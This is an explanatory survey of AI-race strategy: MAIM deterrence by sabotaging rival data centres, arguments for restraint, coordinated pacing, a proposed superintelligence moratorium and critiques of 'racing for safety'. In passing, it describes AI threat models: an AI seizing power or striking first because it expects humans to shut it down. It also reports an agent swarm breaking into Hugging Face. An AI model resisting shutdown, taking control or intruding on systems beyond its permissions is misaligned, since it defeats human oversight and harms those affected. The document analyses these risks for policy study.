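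Secrecy would not help much either. Satellites would spot the building, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that American AI companies were "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence. He said that more than a tenth of their top researchers were Chinese nationals and pointed out that Beijing could pressure their families, though he wasn't accusing the researchers of spying. A company that dismissed all its Chinese nationals, or required everyone to hold a security clearance, would lose much of its workforce.

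Protection therefore takes time, money and talent, the resources a developer in a race can least spare. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years.

Some of this may not last. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies heavily on cyberattacks as the alternative to bombing, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how vulnerable a large, state-backed project would be to them. If such projects learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Better computer security could therefore cause deterrence to fail even if every data centre stayed above ground.

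### Does MAIM already exist?

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default. It argues that because sabotage is relatively easy, the deterrent exists without a treaty and states only have to recognise the situation they are in. Hendrycks was more cautious in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and that Chinese officials weren't yet talking in these terms. He expected decision-makers to adopt this view as AI became more impressive. But deterrence depends on what the other side expects, so a secret minefield deters nobody. Hendrycks's account therefore implies that states had the means to deter each other in 2025, but that much of the deterrent effect was still to come.

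The word "default" also combines a prediction with a recommendation, though someone could expect an outcome and be horrified by it. One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), the post in which Hendrycks announced the paper, complained that it kept presenting desired outcomes as inevitable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025) separates the two. The prediction is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that people should try to make such a standoff stable, because it is the safest likely route to superintelligence.

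Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and puts a rough probability on each, given the ones before:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

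Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how a series of individually plausible steps can lead to an outcome that is less likely than not, and so well short of a default.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the standoff to need maintenance, and they recommend several measures, nearly all taken from the Cold War.

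Nuclear powers worked out the steps that might lead to a launch so that they were less likely to misread one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that AI powers do the same for the steps by which sabotage might escalate. If each side knows that the other is prepared to disrupt a dangerous project, and roughly how, it is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war.

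The superpowers also placed missile silos and command posts far from large cities. Hendrycks links this to "city avoidance", the practice of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities. An attack on a data centre in a remote area would put fewer people in danger. Disabling a power station that serves only the data centre would also anger far fewer people than disabling one that serves a city as well.

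A state considering sabotage needs to know whether a data centre is running an ordinary chatbot or designing the next generation of AI. The proposed model for this transparency is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. Few governments would open an AI laboratory to foreign inspectors out of goodwill, but the authors think the threat of sabotage would give rivals the leverage to insist. They suggest, speculatively, that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting. A human inspector would inevitably learn secrets, but an AI could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied with the rules. Until that works, states would rely on spies, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the concern that they wouldn't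 see enough.

A known ladder of escalation does little to deter a terrorist group or a reckless regime with a large stock of chips. The deterrence proposal therefore includes chip controls, similar to those on enriched uranium and plutonium, to keep advanced AI in the hands of states that respond to threats.

Their least intuitive advice is to leave data centres exposed to sabotage, following the precedent of the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. A state that could shield its data centres might bid for dominance without fear of interruption. They say that even rumours of such a plan could frighten rivals, and they favour formal understandings against it. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks also puts "terrorist-proof" security ahead of "superpower-proof" security. AI companies should be able to keep out criminals and extremists, but he considers keeping out a great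 power's intelligence services extremely difficult and much less important.

On laboratory security, MAIM conflicts with the case for a capability lead. Aschenbrenner and Parrack want laboratories secure against Chinese theft, but under MAIM, security that strong would remove some of the openness that reassures rival states.

The Cold War also supports the opposite advice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry, and proposes to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Both approaches have Cold War precedents, since the superpowers left their cities exposed but hid missiles at sea. The disagreement is over whether a data centre is more like a city or a missile submarine. Protecting it frightens other countries if it is mainly the means to a bid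 for dominance, but leaving it exposed may invite an attack if a country needs it to defend itself.

### MAIM compared with MAD

Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that there were many differences between the two. These are the main ones:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Target of the threat** | The attacker's society | The rival's AI project |
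| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack | A project that looks likely to produce superintelligence |
| **Timing** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **Way of deterring** | Punishment | Mainly denial |
| **Need to know who struck** | The victim must know whom to retaliate against | None, since the project fails whoever sabotaged it |
| **What stays vulnerable** | Populations | Data centres and the projects inside them |
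| **Intended duration** | Indefinite | Some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify |

The biggest difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. A government hopes never to carry out its threat under MAD, because by then deterrence has already failed, but sabotage under MAIM can still get it what it wanted by keeping the superintelligence from being built. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call such sabotage pre-emption, though if it happens months or years before a project could succeed, it is closer to preventive attack, like Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor.

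Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States, China and Russia do, and *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that MAD would continue alongside MAIM. A state that escalated its sabotage would have to worry about how far the other side's retaliation might go. Critics and supporters of MAIM disagree about whether this would restrain the state carrying out the sabotage more than the state building the AI.

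The deterrence formula given earlier shows that relying on denial also makes MAIM more demanding than MAD. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would gain 100 by completing superintelligence and lose 10 if rivals wrecked the project. With no further penalty, deterrence requires a chance of successful sabotage above about 91 per cent. If the sabotage also led to hostilities in which the state lost another 90, the figure would drop to 50 per cent. The need for high odds of success helps to explain why the proposal calls for projects to stay vulnerable. The effect of the added penalty helps to explain why it keeps wider hostilities at the top of the ladder, even though the hope is that no state will go that far.

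*Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence, if the threat works, makes each country slow its own development as well as its rival's. In a race, a country tries to slow its rival while speeding up its own development.

### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer MAIM as an alternative to three other strategies. One is a "hands-off" strategy, under which governments would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Companies could sell chips to any buyer, including adversaries, and publish the weights of their best models, which are the numbers needed to run them. Supporters say that AI favours defenders, so wide access is safe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not find this credible as a matter of national security. Hendrycks thinks attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure such as power grids, so giving everyone the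 same tools would help attackers more than defenders. Opposing safety tests for fear that China will win is also strange if one is willing to sell China the chips.

The second target is a voluntary moratorium, in which the great powers would halt once an AI showed a dangerous ability such as hacking. The authors object that armed forces want exactly those abilities. Without a way to check compliance, each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would continue too. This objection applies to a halt that nobody enforces. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a credible threat to detect and disable violations could make wary rivals willing to sign agreements they would otherwise refuse.

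*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses mostly on the monopoly strategy, especially the "Manhattan Project" for AI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024. It describes a compound in the American desert, full of chips and visible from space, where many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The project would require China to do nothing while the United States either gained permanent dominance or lost control of the AI it built.

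"Superintelligence Strategy" lays out the possible outcomes of an American project to build superintelligence as a tree. The branches depend on whether China sabotages the project, which country pulls ahead, whether the leading country keeps control of the AI's recursive self-improvement, and whether that country obtains a superweapon. The paths end in one country crushing the other, in the death of everyone, or in escalation, which the paper describes as the typical outcome. Even an American project that escaped sabotage and stayed under control could end in escalation if it produced no superweapon, because China would have seen the United States try to overturn the balance of power, though the balance had hardly changed.

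In March 2025, Hendrycks also doubted the plan because Chinese models had nearly caught up and the United States could no longer count on a substantial lead. Parrack's more recent estimate of a ninefold American advantage in computing power weakens that reason, but under the logic of MAIM a bigger lead doesn't make the project safer, because a country that falls further behind has less hope of catching up and more to gain from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

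### Terrorists and economic rivals

Deterrence is one of the paper's three parts, along with competitiveness and nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

Snyder's distinction between deterrence and defence explains why the strategy includes nonproliferation. Some groups have nothing they could be threatened with losing, so the only remaining option is to limit what they are able to do. Three kinds of control are proposed. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling. AI companies would guard model weights against theft and build safeguards into the models, much as firms that make DNA to order screen requests for known pathogens.

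Unlike Amodei's chip controls, the ones in this plan are aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider denying chips to powerful states worth discussing, but it isn't their focus, so they can hope for Chinese help. Hendrycks compares the shared interest to America's interest in Russia keeping track of its nuclear material. Biological weapons are another example, because an AI with expert knowledge of viruses might not give one superpower much advantage over another but could let a small group threaten both. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* lists measures that include ownership records, inspections of data centres, round-the-clock cameras and security features in the chips.

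Under the plan's competitiveness strand, states could still compete to build better robots, drones and chips, and to use AI well in their economies and armed forces, as long as none of them rushed to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States manufacture advanced AI chips at home, because most of its supply depends on Taiwan. In the 2025 interview, Hendrycks cited forecasts that put the chance of a Chinese invasion of the island this decade at 20 per cent or more. Making chips at home is in some tension with deterrence by sabotage, because a fragile supply chain helps make an AI project easy to stop, and a country that makes its own chips has a less fragile one.

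AI companies have a fairly small role in this argument. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that competition largely determines what the companies do, whoever runs them, and that campaigners would achieve more by pressing governments than by asking companies for extra safety work. He does support safety tests before release and requirements that companies tell the government what new models can do.

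The standoff is meant to end eventually. States that wanted the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, since others would be less likely to sabotage a project they could examine. Hendrycks can imagine rivals allowing someone to build superintelligence if the project were multilateral or came with a clear promise to share the benefits, but he expects that to be much later.

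## The case for security through restraint

The case for a capability lead and the case for deterrence both assume that the first country to build superintelligence could gain enormous power over the others. Advocates of restraint think the gain is less certain and the race more dangerous than they seem, so even a purely self-interested country should hold back. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in their July 2025 paper, *Against racing to AGI*.

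By their definition, a country races when its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow developers in other countries. A country that declines to race can still build and sell AI, but it doesn't put being first above everything else.

### What the winner would get

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive strategic advantage may depend more on the size of an AI lead than on reaching a particular level of capability. People who want to race tend to imagine that reaching a certain level gives its owner such an advantage over everyone below it. But if capability came in numbered levels, a country with level-30 AI might be able to dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. In that case, a lead of a few months would bring very little advantage.

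They also think a large gap would be hard to open. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower can distil the leader's models. Most AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level five would reliably keep out a determined state. A rival that fell hopelessly behind could also resort to sabotage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI, and that it is most likely to lose control when progress is very fast. This is their answer to the objection that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a huge one. Even if it did, the result might be that no country has a decisive advantage.

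They don't consider these points conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the value of winning only modestly. Some later developments weaken the points, because Amodei's report of recursive self-improvement and Parrack's estimate of American computing power both make a large gap easier to imagine. The other half of their argument, about the downsides of racing, is stronger.

### What racing adds to the danger

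*Against racing to AGI* lists five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

1. AGI with goals its developers didn't intend takes power from humans.
2. AGI obeys the people who control it, and they use it to dominate everyone else.
3. A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
4. One disruption follows another until society can no longer recover.
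5. Competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until humans have lost control even though each system did what its user wanted.

Supporters of a capability lead hope to use the extra months to work on alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend. Solving it would remove only the first of the five dangers listed. Suppose, for illustration, that each danger had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening. The chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent, and solving alignment completely would lower it only to about 19 per cent. The dangers are in fact connected. Aligned AGI might help prevent some of the others, but it would also be more useful to a would-be dictator.

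Racing could make nuclear war more likely as well. Swarms of AI-guided drones could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear power's red lines. AI might find an enemy's missiles and submarines, or governments might merely fear that it had. Faster military decisions would leave less time for leaders to call each other on a hotline. Diplomats might be able to reduce these dangers, but racing would give them less time to do so.

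The same is true of most political remedies. A legislature can't speed up good lawmaking to match the growth in AI capabilities. Racing also encourages secrecy, and the public can't debate projects it doesn't know about.

The argument most relevant to the case for a lead is about safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the writer Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it could safely handle AI more capable than any it has built. Much of safety research consists of tests that detect when this margin is about to disappear, but a warning is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

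If a race doubles the pace of progress, researchers also have half as long to study each model before a stronger one replaces it, so they learn less about each. Supporters of speed reply, as Amodei did about the pause proposed in 2023, that safety researchers need powerful models to study. That is a good reason to build such models, but not to rush to replace them before researchers have had time to study them.

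### A third risk in an arms race

In October 2026 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung restated the case, which two of them had made earlier, for specialists in international relations, most of whom had written only about narrower military uses of AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, names three dangers for a country that races. The country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humans could lose control of the AI.

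The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is new, because a human government would have controlled the battleships or missiles whoever won those races. International relations scholars call the present system anarchic because no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. If superintelligence escaped control, the AI could be at the top instead, and both countries would have lost. Writers on AI had made this point for years. Rendall and colleagues argue that any analysis of the AI race that omits it is "drastically incomplete".

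They also apply the security dilemma to humans and AIs. Humans might fear that an AI was about to gain an advantage over them, while the AI might expect humans to shut it down. Each would then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Hendrycks and his co-authors that a rival would use force against an AI project. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. That would make them less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to take precautions against losing control.

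They reply that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much. The United States would have to reach superintelligence before China attacked, and then either intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it with bearable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a dictator take power in the United States.

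### If the other side doesn't hold back

The standard objection to restraint is that whoever holds back gives the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic raised this objection in a June 2026 post, which also said that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively. BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026) quotes the company's warning that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe.

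*Against racing to AGI* argues that if the United States races, China will have more reason to think that it must race too. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think an AGI race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models' weights. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still doubted that China was racing to superintelligence. They added that Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China did not look like the act of a government determined to win.

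This is a better answer for governments than for companies. The leading American companies are competing to build stronger models, and their employees say so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, but it is the one that most worries supporters of a capability lead.

If a rival did start to race, they see two ways to change its mind. One is deterrence. They think the kind Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose might buy time, but only until better algorithms let developers do without enormous data centres. It might also encourage each side to train AI that seeks power over its enemies. They leave open whether it is worth the risk.

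Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident about cooperation. Countries could agree on safety tests, or agree not to build AGI at all, and penalise anyone who cheated. If breaking the rules left a country worse off than keeping them, careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage. The Cold War shows that rivals can make such agreements. They argue that once governments understand the dangers, each should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. This would turn a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, into a trust dilemma, where each prefers to cooperate if the other will.

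Hardly anyone proposes a unilateral pause as a complete strategy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), favours a more limited pause, in which any company that fails safety tests must stop training frontier models until it can pass. That company would still lose time, but this is a weaker objection here, because a company that can't pass is unlikely to be the careful leader that others should want to stay ahead.

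Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country could pay for safety research and give away the results, which it could do alone and without slowing down. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because it had no interest in a rogue Soviet officer firing a missile. Countries today likewise have no interest in a rival losing control of an AI. Sharing safety research avoids the objection because it makes the less careful side safer as well. It works only if researchers find methods worth sharing and the other side uses them.

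### Coordinated pacing

Pacing means limiting how fast AI advances without halting it. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), explains that people in the industry prefer pacing to a pause because many of them believe that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. On that view, an indefinite pause is hopeless, but slowing development a little might give people time to put safeguards in place.

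Proposals for AI developers to slow down together predate the term "pacing". *Coordinated Pausing*, an early example, proposed that developers pause together when tests found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought AGI companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code.

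On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It said that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. It therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

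The letter doesn't call for a slowdown yet, so people could sign it without agreeing on whether or when one would be necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be needed but thought it negligent to have no plan. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world was already in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

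Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. An early count found 546 signatories at Anthropic, about 10 per cent of the staff, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. The signatories at these companies include many of the most senior researchers.

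Pacing meets the standard objection by making restraint conditional, so nobody has to slow down until the others do. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and Amodei's three steps are one plan for getting there. But conditional restraint protects nobody until the conditions are met. Martin points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gives them a strong reason to keep going in the meantime.

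Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the letter too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that the letter's "security measures" would help against a self-improving superintelligence.

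### A moratorium on superintelligence

MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its researchers argue that AI companies are not on track to solve alignment before they build it, and that a mistake could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They would keep the halt in place until alignment researchers had a record of success lasting years, which might take decades. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely.

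Their draft treaty would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition. It relies mainly on two limits on training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

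Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models and build specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

The treaty would also ban some research, which its drafters dislike but think unavoidable. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today could be built without being monitored in a little over four years, because it would take fewer than 10^22. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, lists 28 ways to check compliance.

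MIRI would rather not wait for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains similar models. Chips will also have spread further by then, so inspectors will find them harder to track.

Scher and colleagues answer the standard objection by applying the rules to everyone. They accept that a treaty covering only the two superpowers would fail, probably within a couple of years, as the next country caught up. They also admit that their plan gives up the American lead, but they don't consider that much of a loss if the technology would kill its owner. Their answer is the most complete of the three, but it would require the most from governments. They wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign, and proposed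 starting with smaller measures to build confidence.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a ban could last, because if algorithms keep improving, someone will eventually be able to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent this, so the disagreement is partly about whether governments can stop people from discovering better algorithms.

### Enforcing restraint by force

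A treaty that covers everyone needs a way to deal with those who refuse to sign or who cheat. Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, makes the bluntest proposal, calling for airstrikes on rogue data centres. He wanted an indefinite ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he argued, the others should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of letting the work continue, and nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

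Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the nuclear war his own policy might cause. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose an airstrike would certainly stop an AI project but had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that killed half of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the strike would be worthwhile if the project had more than a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky thinks the chance is far higher. A reader who discussed the article online put the chance at about 1 per cent and thought the proposals deranged at that level, but accepted that they would look very different at 50 per cent.

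MIRI's draft treaty is more cautious because it starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and includes a process for settling disputes before anyone takes stronger action. But if those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. These could include much of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, so this form of restraint depends partly on deterrence by denial.

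A treaty limit of 10^24 operations per training run might even make the threat of sabotage more effective, because exceeding it would be a clearer trigger than the start of an intelligence recursion. If a country kept to the limit, inspectors could also reassure it that nobody had grounds to attack it.

It would be much harder to use force against the treaty's own leaders. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless, though they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments that suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

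## The criticism that racing for safety reverses safety reasoning

People who build reactors or aircraft normally have to show that their designs are safe enough before anyone uses them. By contrast, many supporters of a capability lead in AI agree that building it quickly is dangerous, but think letting a rival build it first would be more dangerous. Critics object that how much danger is acceptable in one system then depends on how much people fear another. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes this reasoning as a belief that "the way to make AI safe is to make it unsafe".

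### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Much of the standard method dates from the early nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, helped pioneer formal risk analysis. Khlaaf and West (2025) use his work to criticise the AI industry in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They define risk tolerance as the amount of risk a society will put up with, and a risk threshold as the level above which somebody has to act to reduce the risk.

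For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Designers would aim for about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. The passage that Khlaaf and West quote gives this target both as 10^-8 a year and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which would be 10^-7. One figure must be a mistake, but both are at least a thousand times stricter than the upper limit.

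Engineers use a threshold to work out how much protection to build. Suppose a chemical plant without an emergency shutdown system would have a fatal explosion every year, and society will tolerate one every 20,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail only once in every 20,000 times it is needed. That puts it in Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest of four standard levels. Level 1, the least strict, allows a failure as often as one time in ten.

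The builder then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators often rely on it when they decide whether to approve the plant. The builder has to prove that the plant is acceptably safe, so if the evidence is too weak, the plant doesn't open. Even when the risk is below the threshold, engineers are supposed to keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable.

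Starr thought engineers could estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but the public and its representatives had to set the threshold for how many deaths would be too many. He saw leaving this decision to technical experts as a sign of autocracy. Starr had helped to develop the Hiroshima bomb and thought President Truman was right to use it. Khlaaf and West stress that he worked out his thresholds during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and they see no reason why competition with China should excuse AI companies from having thresholds.

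### How a race changes the rule

Under the ordinary rule, a developer may build a system only if the chance of a catastrophe is below a threshold that somebody fixed in advance. A developer that races for safety uses a different limit. It builds if

a < r × b

where a is the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe, r the chance that a rival builds one if the developer holds back, and b the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe, including by helping the rival to dominate everyone else.

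Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. Holding back then carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, so building its own system with an 8 per cent risk looks like a safety measure. If spies then report that the rival is more reckless than the government thought, and it raises the 20 per cent to 60, the highest risk it can justify for its own system rises from 10 per cent to 30, even though it has learned nothing new about that system.

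Racing also shifts the burden of proof. Uncertainty about a system is ordinarily a reason not to build it, but in a race, uncertainty about the rival becomes a reason to go ahead, because the rival's project might be close to success or badly run. Since both sides keep secrets, there is usually plenty of uncertainty.

The worry that military superiority might not make a country safer predates the current AI race. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, raised it in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He accepted the reasons for seeking superiority, including deterrence, but pointed out that deterrence reduces attacks, "not accidents". He expected the American military to lose control of some of the complex and opaque technologies it was creating, including AI. Rivals would soon copy those technologies and probably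 spend less on safety. Progress towards superiority would therefore increase the risk of losing control.

Danzig didn't think anyone could estimate that risk reliably, and he doubted that keeping humans "in the loop" would help much. He recommended shifting some effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents, and designing systems that can recover from failure. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents, for example through shared reporting systems and contingency plans.

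### The Compton threshold

Critics of the AI race often contrast it with a story from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, supposedly decided that the work should stop if the chance of this was more than about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work continued.

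AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe much higher. The low end of the range Nate Soares gave, 2 per cent, is nearly 7,000 times Compton's limit, and 10 per cent is more than 33,000 times. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate their own chance of losing control of a superintelligence, a probability he called the "Compton constant".

The evidence for the number is thin. The number comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 17 years after the event, based on an interview with Compton. Some retellings have turned it into one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Hans Bethe, who worked on the original calculations, later objected that odds were irrelevant because the reaction was physically impossible. A 1946 Los Alamos report compares the energy such a reaction would produce with the energy it would lose, and doesn't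 give a probability.

Compton's 1956 memoir has no number either, but it describes a stricter rule, that nobody should ever build the bomb unless the physicists firmly concluded that it couldn't ignite the air or the sea. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take a chance on ending humanity. If he remembered this correctly, he didn't let fear of a rival, even Nazi Germany, raise the level of risk he would accept.

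Others in the nuclear programme were less careful. Abiri quotes a 2017 Harvard report by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, which concludes that the programme's leaders ran tests without being confident about the effects on the atmosphere or having imagined the danger of thermonuclear fallout. The leaders worried more that deterrence would fail. This makes Starr a weaker precedent for Khlaaf and West, because the limits they quote were for power stations, and people building weapons during the same arms race sometimes reasoned much as AI developers do now.

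### Changing what "safety" means

Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering but changing what the words mean. To an engineer, a safe system doesn't harm people or its surroundings, even when it works as its designers intended. In AI, "safety" often means alignment, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. A targeting system could be perfectly aligned with its operator's wishes and still be unsafe because it mistakes buses for troop carriers.

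The critics make a similar complaint about safety cases. A safety case should show that a system meets a threshold, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses one to set the threshold, so the developer both chooses the threshold and claims to have met it. Anthropic proposed a case that its models wouldn't "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counted as a catastrophe or how unlikely it had to be.

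Vice President Vance used "safety" in its newer sense when he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. Khlaaf and West reply that the reliable power stations he called for depend on safety engineering.

Critics argue that looser standards weaken the armed forces they are supposed to help. One reason is that an officer responsible for managing risk may approve a system because its documents use familiar terms. Another is that general tests reveal little about how well a system will do a particular military job. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements. AI developers, by contrast, often test whether a model can solve puzzles and treat the result as evidence that it will be useful in command and control.

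Small errors also compound when one system's output feeds into the next. If a targeting process has five steps and each is right 95 per cent of the time, the whole process is right only about 77 per cent of the time. Khlaaf and West's main example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, although the models were known to be less accurate in Arabic. The forces also estimated the number of civilians near a target from mobile phone data, which missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out.

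An adversary can also exploit an unreliable system. Military models built on commercial ones depend on some of the same data and suppliers, so an adversary could tamper with the data or steal the model. The US Navy's chief information officer has said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. The United States gains little from deploying a system first if China can turn that system against it.

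This part of the argument answers some supporters of racing on their own terms, but it is mostly about putting today's models into weapons and military planning. A country could be strict about that and still race to build superintelligence in a laboratory. Khlaaf and West also dismiss fears about autonomous AI as speculative. That position became harder to defend after April 2025, when they took it, because a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

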